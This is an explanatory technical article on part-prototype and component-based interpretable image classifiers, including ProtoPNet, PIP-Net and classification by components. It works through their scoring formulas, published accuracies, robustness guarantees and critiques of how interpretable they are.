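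1. For every prototype and every cell, add up the squared differences between the two lists. The result is the squared distance, d².
2. Convert each distance to a similarity, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant that keeps the result finite.
3. Keep each prototype's highest similarity over the 49 cells and discard the rest.
4. For each class, multiply the 2,000 similarities by that class's weights and add the products. The total is the class's logit.
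5. Apply a softmax to the logits.

If ε is 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 for a perfect match, 2.4 for a squared distance of 0.1, and 0.7 for a squared distance of 1. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a bird's head scored 6.499 against the stored head of a red-bellied woodpecker, and its wing scored 4.392 against a stored wing.

The invented score sheet below has three classes with two prototypes each. Every prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others.

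| Class | Similarity to its stored head | Similarity to its stored wing | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.67 |
| Tanager | 2.1 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 0.24 |
| Finch | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.09 |

The head adds exactly 3.0 to the cardinal's logit, but the probability of 0.67 also depends on the rows for the other classes, and the real bird network has 199 of those.

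The weights of 0 are a simplification. ProtoPNet starts training with a weight of −0.5 between each class and every other class's prototypes, so looking like a tanager lowers the cardinal's logit. While all these weights are equal, they only make the probabilities more extreme. If S is the sum of a class's own similarities and T is the sum over all classes, the class's logit is S − 0.5(T − S), or 1.5S − 0.5T. The second term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the softmax, and the result is the same as if each class had a weight of 1.5 for its own prototypes and 0 for all others. In the example, the cardinal's probability rises from 0.67 to 0.79.

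Adding 5 to a prototype's weight for every class leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so many different sets of weights give the same probabilities, as with the curves of additive models. ProtoPNet's training picks one of these sets by penalising the weights between a class and other classes' prototypes, which brings most of those weights close to zero.

That penalty applies in the last of three training stages. The first stage trains the backbone and the prototypes together and keeps the weights fixed. It adds two penalties to the cross-entropy loss. One pulls some patch of each training picture towards a prototype of its own class, and the other pushes all the picture's patches away from the prototypes of other classes. The second stage replaces each prototype with the features of the nearest patch from a training picture of the same class, so that each prototype can be shown as part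 of a real picture. The third stage adjusts only the weights.

Replacing the prototypes changes the network's outputs. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only a little and the leading class is far enough ahead. But with ten prototypes per class, their formula requires the leading class's logit to exceed the next highest by more than 20 × log 2, or about 13.9. This means odds of about a million to one between the two classes, so the guarantee covers only predictions that were already nearly certain.

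### A tree that mixes probabilities

Few people would check 2,000 comparisons. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) arranges the prototypes in a decision tree called ProtoTree, with one prototype at each branching point. The network finds the image patch closest to that prototype, at distance d, and sends the picture down both branches, with weight exp(−d) on the right branch ("present") and the remaining weight on the left ("absent"). Each leaf holds a learned set of class probabilities. The output is the average of these sets, each weighted by the product of the branch weights on the path to its leaf.

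Suppose a small tree tests for a red chest and then, on the right-hand branch, for a black wing. Distances of 0.105 and 0.223 give shares of 0.90 and 0.80.

| Leaf | Share reaching it | Tanager | Cardinal | Finch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red chest, black wing | 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Red chest, no black wing | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| No red chest | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
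| Weighted average | | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Because no softmax follows the averaging, the leaves' contributions add up to the probability itself. The first leaf contributes 0.68 of the tanager's 0.70. ProtoPNet's score sheet breaks down only the logit this way. It is less clear whether to call the shares probabilities, as Nauta, van Bree and Seifert do. A share of 0.90 lies between 0 and 1, but training does not tie it to how often a patch at that distance shows a red chest.

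Once leaves that favour no class are pruned, the bird tree has about 200 prototypes. A simplified version follows a single route to one leaf, making eight decisions on average. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert report that this simplification does not reduce accuracy, but it changes the probabilities. In the example, the single route leads to the first leaf, and the tanager's probability becomes 0.94 instead of 0.70.

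### PIP-Net's shorter score sheet

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) returned to the score sheet but made it much shorter. It applies a softmax across the prototypes in each cell of its grid, so that each cell is assigned, as far as possible, to one prototype. A prototype's highest value over the grid is its presence score, between 0 and 1. To score a class, PIP-Net multiplies the presence scores by the class's weights and adds the products. The weights cannot be negative, so a part can only count in favour of a class.

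Training also pushes most weights to zero. On birds, the best version has 495 prototypes, and more than 99% of its possible weights are zero. A typical prediction involves ten prototypes, four of which count towards the predicted class.

When PIP-Net is in use, it outputs the raw scores and not probabilities. It needs probabilities only for the cross-entropy loss in training, where it replaces each score s with log(s² + 1) before applying the softmax. The exponential in the softmax undoes the logarithm, so the formula simplifies to:

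probability of class c = (s² + 1 for class c) / sum of (s² + 1) over all classes

A class with a score of zero still adds 1 to the total. With 200 species, one species must therefore score about 42 to reach a probability of 0.90, even when all the others score zero. If it has three parts, all fully present, each needs a weight of about 14. The training formula therefore favors large weights in PIP-Net, which have drawn criticism.

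### When a weaker resemblance wins

Saralajew and colleagues point out that unbounded weights can prevent the class with the closest match from winning, contrary to what the slogan "this looks like that" suggests. For example, PIP-Net's weights average 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay. With these weights, a blue jay part with a presence of 0.5 adds 7.05 points to its class's score, while a green jay part with a presence of 0.8 adds only 6.96.

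In the main example, PIP-Net classified a photograph of a fish crow as a common raven. The best match was a patch of feathers, which correctly counted towards the crow. A hooked beak was a weaker match, but it counted towards the raven with a higher weight, which decided the result. In another case, PIP-Net misclassified an image because its prototype for the head colouring that scarlet and summer tanagers share carried more weight for the scarlet tanager.

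These examples show that a reader who looks only at the pictures can be misled. They don't show that the score sheet is unfaithful, since anyone who multiplies each presence by its weight can see why the raven won. Unequal weights can be reasonable, because a distinctive beak should count for more than feathers that many black birds share. But without a common scale, a reader cannot tell whether a weight of 14 is justified, which is why Saralajew and colleagues use probabilities as weights in their own last layer.

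The evidence for overweighting consists of selected examples and a comparison of weights across classes. It shows that the problem exists, but not how many of PIP-Net's errors it causes.

### What counts as similar

Even with sensible weights, the explanation depends on whether people would agree that two parts are similar, and the network computes similarity from its backbone's unnamed features. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if it scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. They trained three ProtoPNets on the bird photographs, each with a different backbone, and showed that the network can give high similarity scores to patches that look different to a person and low scores to patches that look alike.

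In one experiment, the researchers took a correctly classified photograph in which the network had matched a stored image of a head to the bird's head. They then searched for a small change to the pixels that would move the match elsewhere, altering each colour value by at most 8 of its 255 steps. People could not see the change, but the network now matched the stored head to the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity than before. It still classified all the altered photographs correctly, so the explanation became absurd without any change in the class.

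Noise designed to fool a network also works on nearly all ordinary image networks, and Hoffmann and colleagues concede that this result is not very surprising. In their other experiment, which needed no attacker, they compressed the training pictures of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen when pictures come from different sources. They then compared each network's response to compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test pictures. The two versions look almost identical to a person, but in the published examples the similarity to the best-matching prototype fell sharply without the compression. Accuracy also fell.

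The networks had evidently learned to use traces of compression as evidence for a species. The explanation showed a bird's head next to a similar head but did not reveal the role of the compression. A person may notice something odd about a bird, but Hoffmann and colleagues worry more about medical scans, where doctors might hope to learn from the network which patterns matter. They found that training on altered pictures made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate.

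The location of a match can also mislead. ProtoPNet marks the region of the photograph that corresponds to the best-matching cells. If the photograph is divided evenly, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, but the backbone mixes information from neighbouring positions at every layer, so a cell's features can depend on a much larger area. A prototype that seems to respond to a beak may partly respond to the branch behind it. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, call this spatial explanation misalignment. Their benchmark changes the background, keeps the marked region the same, and measures how much the prototype's response changes. If the response depended only on the marked region, it would not change.

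They also propose a remedy. *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), describes it as an extra training penalty that encourages a prototype to respond to the full picture in the same way as to a version showing only the relevant part.

### Whether the explanations help people

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people decide when to trust a prediction. The study had nearly 1,000 participants and covered four methods: ProtoPNet; ProtoTree; BagNet, which classifies from small image patches; and GradCAM, which produces post-hoc heat maps. The explanations made participants trust the predictions, including the wrong ones, but were not distinct enough for participants to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

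One likely reason is that ProtoPNet searches the whole photograph for the best match to each prototype of every class. Even a wrong class will therefore usually have some matches that look reasonable, such as a wing next to another wing. The similarity scores don't always help either. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce an example from the study in which a ProtoTree assigned similarities between 0.960 and 0.993 to pairs of patches that may not look alike to a person.

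The study casts serious doubt on the claim that showing the reasoning is enough to make a prediction easy to check. It came before PIP-Net and the other designs that tried to bring the network's measure of similarity closer to human judgment, so it does not settle whether later networks do better.

### The designers' repairs

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues accept that earlier networks had a "semantic gap" between similarity in the network's features and similarity to the human eye. They think it arises mainly because training forces all pictures of a class towards the same prototypes. In their example, a child in a drawing is happy if the drawing also contains the sun or a dog. A network that only has to recognise the happy class could learn one prototype that responds to both. It would classify every drawing correctly, but its explanation might match a dog with a sun.

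PIP-Net therefore learns its prototypes before it learns the classes. It receives two altered versions of each picture that a person would still consider similar, and learns to assign corresponding patches to the same prototype. A penalty makes it use all the prototypes, since it could otherwise succeed by assigning every patch to one.

To test the result, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues took the ten bird patches that best matched each prototype and checked how often they contained the same labelled body part, a share they call purity. The table gives their purity figures on test pictures, along with the sizes and accuracies they report.

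| Network | Prototypes for birds | Purity | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 0.46 | 79.2% | 86.1% |
| ProtoPShare | 400 | 0.43 | 74.7% | 86.4% |
| ProtoPool | 202 | 0.36 | 85.5% | 88.9% |
| ProtoTree | 202 | 0.14 | 82.2% | 86.6% |
| PIP-Net, ResNet backbone | 731 | 0.65 | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt backbone | 495 | 0.93 | 84.3% | 88.2% |

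ProtoPShare and ProtoPool are variants of ProtoPNet whose classes share prototypes. Among the older networks, those with fewer prototypes tend to have lower purity, so a short explanation is not always clear. The lower purity is expected if each prototype has to represent several things.

PIP-Net's prototypes are purer than those of older networks, but much of the difference comes from the backbone. The older networks' purity of 0.46 was measured with ResNet backbones, so the fair comparison is with PIP-Net's 0.65 on a ResNet rather than its 0.93 on a different backbone. Purity also doesn't show why a prototype responds to a part. A prototype that responds to ten beaks would have the same purity whether it detected their shape, their colour or some trace of compression. A useful prototype for "anything bright blue" would score badly because it doesn't correspond to one body part.

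Other repairs try to make it clearer what a prototype responds to. *ProtoConcepts* shows several example patches for each prototype, and *LucidPPN* separates colour from shape and texture. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds an explanation to each prototype after training. According to Elhadri and colleagues, the method changes one property of a picture, such as its colour, and checks whether the prototype still responds. This can give a faithful answer because it tests the network itself, but it adds a separate explanation to a network designed not to need one.

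ProtoViT replaces the usual backbone with a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network. It also divides each prototype into smaller pieces that can shift position, and it filters out irrelevant pieces. A fixed rectangle often contains several things, so smaller pieces can make it clearer which of them matters.

Prototypes can be useful even when people misjudge individual matches. Elhadri and colleagues show a PIP-Net for skin lesions that learned a prototype for coloured patches, which appeared only beside benign lesions in the training pictures. A person can notice this shortcut by looking through the prototypes, whereas an ordinary network has no prototypes to inspect. *ProtoPDebug* lets users flag misleading prototypes and trains the network not to learn them again. However, this feedback can lower accuracy if users reject informative features, and malicious feedback can corrupt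 the network.

Despite these repairs, Elhadri and colleagues conclude that part-prototype networks are not intrinsically interpretable in practice, because the prototypes don't come with meanings people can understand. They also report that retraining the same network can produce different prototypes, and that researchers have not agreed on how to measure the quality of the explanations. Tests with experts on real tasks would be the most convincing evidence, but they are rare because of their expense.

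### Accuracy on the same backbone

Measuring how much accuracy a network loses by using prototypes requires comparing two networks with the same backbone, one with a prototype layer and one without. Chen and colleagues did this for six backbones, using bird photographs cropped to the bird and averaging over three training runs.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network | Difference (percentage points) |
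|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

ProtoPNet did better on the two weakest backbones and worse on the other four. On cars, the difference was at most 3 points. Chen and colleagues also added the logits of three ProtoPNets with different backbones, which raised accuracy on the cropped birds to 84.8%. The combined network still scores each class by its resemblance to prototypes, but it has 6,000 of them, so its explanation is three times as long as a single network's.

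Cropping the photographs to the bird also improves accuracy, but it requires someone to have marked where the bird is. On uncropped photographs, the versions with VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 reached only 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7%.

A comparison with a more modern backbone is less favourable. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues trained PIP-Net on PartImageNet, which contains 158 of ImageNet's classes and is more varied than a collection of birds or cars. With a ConvNeXt backbone, PIP-Net was right 85% of the time and the ordinary network 91%, so PIP-Net made about two-thirds more errors. They had not tuned PIP-Net further for accuracy on these pictures, so more tuning might narrow the gap. The gap may also differ on the full ImageNet.

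Later designs score higher. Saralajew and colleagues list ProtoViT at 85.8% on birds, 92.4% on cars and 93.3% on a collection of 37 cat and dog breeds, where PIP-Net reached 92.0%. But they give no figures for ordinary networks with the same backbones, so it is unclear whether the newest designs have closed the gap with ordinary classifiers. The improvement over ProtoPNet may come from better prototypes, a better backbone or both. Elhadri and colleagues, whose survey covers work published up to 2025, still list uncompetitive accuracy as one reason people are more likely to use black-box models. They add that prototype networks can take longer to train, have more settings to tune and often process pictures more slowly.

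## Classification by components, where the output is a probability by construction

Classification by components uses only probabilities, rather than unbounded weights like PIP-Net's. It applies the rules of probability to how likely a part is to appear in the picture and how likely a class is to require that part. This gives each class a number between 0 and 1, with no softmax over the class scores.

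### Parts that every class can use

Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues proposed the design in *Classification-by-Components* (2019) and named it after a theory by the psychologist Irving Biederman. In this theory, people recognise an object by breaking it into simple parts and matching these with what they know about each kind of object. Like a prototype, a component is a learned part, but it doesn't belong to any one class. It can support one class when it is present, support another when it is absent, and be irrelevant to a third.

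The handwritten digit 1 illustrates all three kinds of reasoning about components. A vertical bar supports "1" when it is present (positive reasoning), and curves support it when they are absent (negative reasoning). A stroke along the bottom makes no difference, because some people write it and others don't (indefinite reasoning).

The network calculates a class's output in three steps:

1. The backbone turns both the picture and each component into features. A similarity function compares them and gives a detection probability d between 0 and 1, which is 1 if the features are identical.
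2. Each pairing of a class with a component has three learned probabilities that sum to 1. The component must be present with probability r⁺, must be absent with probability r⁻, and is unimportant with probability r⁰.
3. A component agrees with a class if it is present and must be, or absent and must be. The class's output is the probability of agreement, given that the component is important:

p = Σ [d r⁺ + (1 − d) r⁻] / Σ (r⁺ + r⁻)

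The sums run over all the components. Suppose there are two, with detection probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. A class requires the first to be present with probability 0.6 and the second to be absent with probability 0.4. The remaining probability for each component is the probability that it is unimportant to the class. The top of the fraction is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.86 and the bottom is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so the output is 0.86.

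Saralajew and colleagues tested the 2019 design on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With ten components, the network nearly always learned one whole digit for each class. They then allowed only nine, which left one digit without a component of its own. In the published example, that digit was the 1, and the network recognised it mostly by the absence of a component shaped like an 8. Accuracy was about 99.3%.

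The design also helped explain an error. One network had learned that a 9 has a stroke at the top and a 4 does not. An attack program altered a picture of a 4, too slightly for people to notice, until the network classified it as a 9. The breakdown of the two outputs showed that the attack had brightened a few pixels where the top stroke of a 9 would be, so the picture no longer met a condition for "4" and now met one for "9".

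Explanations were much longer on ImageNet, where the network used 5,000 components on top of a ResNet-50 backbone that was not trained further. On average, a class had about five components with a positive reasoning probability above 0.75 and 2,782 with a negative one above that level. The correct class was among the network's five highest outputs for 82.4% of the pictures, about the same as for AlexNet, a network from 2012 (82.8%).

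In a simplified case of that imbalance, a class fully requires five components, fully requires the absence of 2,782 others, and ignores the rest. A picture with none of these 2,787 components then gets an output of 2,782/2,787, or 99.8%. Real outputs were less extreme because the detection probabilities were not all close to 0 or 1. Even so, an explanation that consists mainly of thousands of missing components is of little use to a person.

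### Certainty from almost no evidence

In their 2024 paper, Saralajew and colleagues found a flaw in the formula. Multiply every r⁺ and r⁻ of a class by the same factor α, and let r⁰ take up the difference. The output becomes

Σ [d αr⁺ + (1 − d) αr⁻] / Σ (αr⁺ + αr⁻) = p

because α cancels. In the example above, a factor of 0.001 makes the first component 99.94% unimportant and the second 99.96% unimportant, but the output is still 0.86. If the first component were certainly present and the second certainly absent, the output would be 1. The class would then be certain on the strength of two components that its own probabilities describe as almost irrelevant.

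Additive models have a similar problem, since many sets of curves describe the same predictions. The remedy is simpler here, because dividing each r⁺ and r⁻ by their total gives its actual share of the output, which does not depend on α. A reader who knows about the flaw can therefore recover a correct explanation, but the learned probabilities are misleading if taken at face value.

Saralajew and colleagues also blame the flaw for poor training, because it allows a wide range of equivalent solutions. When they trained the 2019 design to compare digits pixel by pixel, several of its components were copies of one another. One network had no components for 4, 5, 8 and 9, and its reasoning for those four digits was almost identical, so it chose among them more or less at random. The corrected design reached 87.4% accuracy, against 81.8% for the 2019 design. With a measure of distance that tolerates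 small distortions of a digit, the difference shrank to 95.9% against 95.0%, so the flaw does not always reduce accuracy much.

### The corrected formula

The corrected model drops importance and gives each class its own set of priors instead. A prior is the share of a class's decision that rests on one component, and a class's priors sum to 1. With b for the prior and r for the probability that the class requires the component, the output is

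p = Σ b [r d + (1 − r)(1 − d)]

A component is irrelevant to a class if its prior is 0. Scaling all the priors is no longer possible, because they would stop summing to 1.

The table applies the formula to two classes, with the same detection probabilities as before. Class A requires component 1 and the absence of component 2. Class B requires the opposite.

| Class | Component | Detection | Required | Prior | Contribution |
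|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| A | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| A | Total | | | 1.0 | 0.86 |
| B | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| B | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
| B | Total | | | 1.0 | 0.15 |

The contributions add up to the output itself, and not just to a logit as in ProtoPNet or an additive model.

The formula is still a weighted sum with a constant, like an ordinary classification head. For class A it can be rewritten as 0.4 + 0.6d₁ − 0.4d₂, which again gives 0.86. Unlike in an ordinary head, the weights are restricted. The network learns two numbers for each component and class, one for "required" and one for "required absent", and applies a softmax to all of a class's numbers so that they sum to 1. This softmax acts on the weights within a class, not on the scores of competing classes.

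A small ambiguity remains when a class requires a component with probability 0.5. The component then contributes half its prior whether or not it is in the picture, so replacing it with another such component changes no prediction. At the extreme, a class that requires every component with probability 0.5 has an output of 0.5 for every picture. Saralajew and colleagues point this out but say they never observed it. Training discourages it, because an output can reach 0 or 1 only if the requirements and detections that count are themselves 0 or 1.

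### The event behind the number

The output passes one of the tests for transparency, which was whether a class probability is the probability of an event that can be named. It is the probability that the class and the picture agree about a component picked at random according to the class's priors. Most readers would have a different event in mind, but an output of 0.86 for class A does not mean that A is the right answer for 86% of such pictures.

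The outputs of different classes need not sum to 1, so the 2019 paper calls them a "possibility vector". The outputs for A and B happen to sum to 1.01. If we add a class C that requires both components, with priors of 0.9 and 0.1, its output is 0.81 + 0.02 = 0.83. The outputs for A and B don't change, so the total rises to 1.84. This independence makes each output easier to explain, since a person can understand A's 0.86 without looking at any other class, but it also means that two incompatible classes can both have outputs above 0.8.

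Dividing each output by the total would make the outputs sum to 1 but would not make them useful frequencies, because wrong classes often agree considerably with a picture. In one of the 2019 digit networks, every digit had a fairly high base output because the encoded digits often overlapped by about half. If a picture of a bird scored 0.90 for the correct species and 0.50 for each of 199 others, dividing by the total would give the correct species less than 1%.

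The training loss gives another reason not to read the outputs as frequencies. The corrected model does not use cross-entropy but a margin loss:

loss = max(highest wrong output − correct output + γ, 0)

The deep version sets the margin γ to 0.025. The loss is zero once the correct class leads by that much, so outputs of 0.525 and 0.500 have the same loss as outputs of 0.99 and 0.01.

Suppose that, among pictures the network cannot tell apart, 70% show class A and 30% show class B, and no other class comes close. Let g be A's lead over B. For leads between −0.025 and 0.025, the average loss is

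0.7 × (0.025 − g) + 0.3 × (0.025 + g) = 0.025 − 0.4g

which falls as g grows. Beyond 0.025 only the pictures of B still incur a loss, and it rises with g. The best lead is therefore exactly 0.025. It would also be 0.025 if 99% of the pictures showed A. With cross-entropy, the best probabilities for A would be 0.70 in the first case and 0.99 in the second.

Actual leads can be larger, because the same weights have to work for all pictures at once. But the margin loss does not tie the size of a lead to how often the class is correct, so a very accurate network of this kind could still be badly calibrated. The detection probabilities could be badly calibrated too, because a value of 0.9 follows from a similarity between features, and training does not check whether the component is present in 90% of such cases.

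### Accuracy with a deep backbone

Saralajew and colleagues tested the corrected model on the same photographs of birds, cars, and cat and dog breeds as before. They replaced PIP-Net's last layer with their own and kept its backbone and pretraining. They trained each network five times and report the average accuracy.

| Network | Backbone | Birds | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt | 84.3% | 88.2% | 92.0% |
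| Classification by components | ConvNeXt | 87.8% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| The same, positive reasoning only | ConvNeXt | 28.6% | 25.3% | 69.5% |
| PIP-Net | ResNet-50 | 82.0% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| Classification by components | ResNet-50 | 83.3% | 92.7% | 90.1% |

The new last layer is easier to read than PIP-Net's, which allows any positive weights, and it was more accurate with both backbones on all three datasets. With ConvNeXt, it also did better than ProtoViT, the strongest part-prototype network in the comparison.

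Saralajew and colleagues attribute the gain to negative reasoning, because accuracy collapsed without it. They also explain why a class may need it, using two similar classes that share all their features except one. Suppose classes A and B share four features, and only A has a fifth. If each class's score can count only the presence of features, with equal weights that sum to 1, a picture of A scores 5/5 for A and 4/4 for B, which is a tie. If B also requires the absence of the fifth feature, the picture meets only four of B's five conditions, so B's score drops to 0.8 and A wins.

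PIP-Net reaches 84.3% accuracy on birds without negative reasoning. Its weights need not sum to 1, so class A can have a higher total than class B. The collapse therefore comes from excluding negative reasoning while also requiring the weights to sum to 1, and it doesn't show that networks without that requirement need negative reasoning.

The training loss may also have contributed to the drop in accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues describe the positive-only version as a PIP-Net with a softmax on the weights in place of the original constraint, which means a class score s cannot exceed 1. If this version kept PIP-Net's training formula, which gives each class a probability proportional to s² + 1, the highest possible probability for the correct class among 200 bird species would be 2/201, or about 1%, even with a perfect match. For 37 pet breeds it would be about 5%, which is consistent with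 accuracy falling least on pets.

The ResNet-50 results also suggest that negative reasoning isn't the only explanation for the improvement. This version beat PIP-Net by 6.2 points on cars, although Saralajew and colleagues observe that it rarely uses negative reasoning. It has 2,000 components, compared with 768 for the ConvNeXt version. Some of the improvement probably comes from the margin loss or from requiring the weights to sum to a fixed total.

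### Readable weights on unreadable parts

The published explanations show how negative reasoning works on birds. The network recognised a vermilion flycatcher partly by its pointed beak and partly because it lacked the broad beak of a cardinal, another red bird. For the fish crow that PIP-Net took for a raven, the presence of smooth throat feathers and the absence of a hooked beak and large claws supported "fish crow". The calculation for "raven" also used the smooth throat feathers, as a component that should be absent.

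Related species tended to rely on the same components. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the priors of the black-footed albatross and those of the Laysan albatross was 1.1, compared with 5.1 and 4.4 for two species of auklet. This divergence cannot normally exceed 1, so the figures must be on some other scale, and only their order is informative.

Other explanations were less reassuring. The network classified one photograph as a cardinal partly because there was no water in the background. Few cardinals in the collection are photographed near water, so the rule helps on these pictures, but it would count against a cardinal at the edge of a lake. In the fish crow example, the largest contribution to the output for "raven" came from a component that Saralajew and colleagues could not interpret. Fish crow still received the higher probability, because the priors limit how much any one component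 can contribute.

The researchers could not explain why one component mattered more than another. When a patch covered both bird and background, they often could not tell which the network had used. These problems, along with the black-box backbone, are why they call the deep version only partially interpretable. They also warn that users may read their own expectations into a component, and that the field has no good quantitative way to check such readings.

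### A version without a backbone

The shallow version removes the black box by comparing pictures pixel by pixel. Its components are pictures, and its detection probability falls exponentially with the squared difference between the pixels. Saralajew and colleagues consider this version fully interpretable. One variant, which compares small patches, learned two ways to recognise a 7. It requires an upper right corner and the absence of circles for the American style, and the bar across the middle for the European style.

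On MNIST, they compared the shallow version with a radial basis function (RBF) network. The RBF network uses the same kind of similarity to stored pictures, but its last layer has unrestricted weights and produces logits for a softmax. Each network had 20 stored pictures. The table includes results with a separate temperature for each component and with one temperature shared by all components. The temperature controls how quickly similarity falls with distance.

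| Network | Training loss | Own temperatures | Shared temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted RBF network | Cross-entropy | 92.2% | 91.9% |
| Corrected model | Margin | 87.4% | 86.6% |
| Corrected model | Robustness | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| Positive reasoning only | Cross-entropy | 77.3% | 74.1% |
| Positive reasoning only | Robustness | 85.8% | 91.7% |

In the main comparison, the corrected model was right 87.4% of the time and the unrestricted network 92.2%. Saralajew and colleagues attribute the 4.8-point difference to the restrictions that make the model interpretable, but the two networks were also trained with different loss functions. With a shared temperature and a loss designed for robustness, the corrected model reached 92.5%, slightly more than the unrestricted network.

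The same results show that negative reasoning helps, but most of the difference disappears when both networks are trained the same way. The network with only positive reasoning was about 10 points behind the corrected model when it was trained with cross-entropy. When both networks used the robustness loss, it was behind by 2.0 points with separate temperatures and by 0.8 with a shared one. This makes it more plausible that the collapse on birds and cars also came largely from the training.

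All these accuracies are low for MNIST, where the 2019 design reached 99.3% with a small convolutional backbone. Comparing raw pixels makes every step readable, but it also makes a slightly shifted or slanted digit look very different from the stored one.

### How much a picture can change

Because the formula is simple, one can calculate how far an input can move before the predicted class could change. Moving an input by a distance m changes its distance to any component by at most m. If the detection probability is exp(−distance/σ), where σ is the temperature, the move multiplies each detection probability by a factor between exp(−m/σ) and exp(m/σ).

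Apply this to classes A and B in the table of contributions, where A leads by 0.86 − 0.15 = 0.71. Component 1 favours A in both sums, with a combined weight of 0.6 + 0.5, so it adds 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 to the lead. Component 2 favours B and takes away 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A constant of 0.4 − 0.5 takes away another 0.10. In the worst case, the first term shrinks while the second grows:

lead ≥ 0.99 exp(−m/σ) − 0.18 exp(m/σ) − 0.10

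The right-hand side reaches zero when m is about 0.73σ, so no smaller change can make B overtake A. With more classes, the guaranteed distance is the smallest one found by repeating the calculation for each rival. Saralajew and colleagues prove this in general, with a somewhat weaker version for squared distances. The robustness loss in the table above trains the network to increase the guaranteed distance.

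The guarantee is valid but very conservative. The tests on MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, allowed changes to each image of up to 1.0 in total Euclidean distance. The corrected model with the ordinary margin loss still classified 68.1% of the digits correctly under a strong automated attack, but the formula guaranteed only 0.2%. Training for robustness raised the guaranteed share to 15.2%, with 62.8% accuracy under attack. Generalized learning vector quantization, an older prototype method, had a guaranteed share of 32.3%.

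For the deep version, the guarantee covers only changes in the backbone's features. An imperceptible change to the pixels may still change the features greatly, as it did when an altered photograph made ProtoPNet match a bird's head to another bird's stomach.

### Rules joined by AND, OR and NOT

Classification by components averages over its conditions, so strong evidence from one can make up for the failure of another. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) combines probabilities more strictly. Its network learns rules for tabular data. Each rule joins several conditions with AND, some of them negated with NOT. The rules for a class are joined with OR, so the class applies if any of its rules does.

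The probability of a rule is a product, and the probability of a class is 1 minus the probability that nothing supports it:

rule = a × (product of the required conditions' probabilities) × (product of 1 − probability for the negated conditions)

class = 1 − (1 − o) × (product of 1 − probability for the class's rules)

The constants *a* and *o* account for facts missing from the data. If a table records shape but not colour, it does not show whether an object is a green ball. The rule "ball" can still predict "green ball", with *a* equal to the share of balls that are green. The constant *o* is the probability that the class applies when none of its rules apply.

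With a = 1, a rule that requires a condition with probability 0.9 and negates one with probability 0.2 gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, compared with class A's average of 0.86. If the required condition has probability 0, the product is 0, but class A would still get 0.32 from the absence of component 2. A product suits definitions in which every condition is necessary. In photographs, a part such as a bird's beak may be hidden behind a leaf, so an average is more suitable.

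During training, each condition also has a weight between −1 (the rule requires the condition's negation) and 1 (the rule requires the condition). A rule with weights of 0.80 for "ball", −0.65 for "green" and 0.15 for "heavy" is hard to interpret, so after training Perreault and colleagues set each weight in turn to −1, 0 or 1, whichever gives the lowest loss. The weights in the example might become 1, −1 and 0, which means "a ball that is not green". They then remove unnecessary conditions and reset a and o to frequencies in the training data. If a rule covers 50 patients and 45 of them have the disease, a becomes 0.9.

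These constants are closer to what people usually mean by a probability than the priors in classification by components are. The training loss, which is the squared difference between the output and the correct answer (0 or 1), also helps. If 70% of indistinguishable cases belong to a class, the best output under this loss is 0.70, whereas a margin loss depends only on the lead over the next class. Penalties that keep the rules short, and the later rounding of the weights, can move the outputs away from this optimum.

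### Where the product goes wrong

Multiplying probabilities is correct only if the events are independent, and Perreault and colleagues make three such assumptions. The first is that whether a condition holds in a particular case is independent of which conditions the rules require. The second is that a rule requiring one condition doesn't change the probability that it requires another. Once every weight is −1, 0 or 1, no uncertainty about the rules remains, so these two assumptions no longer matter.

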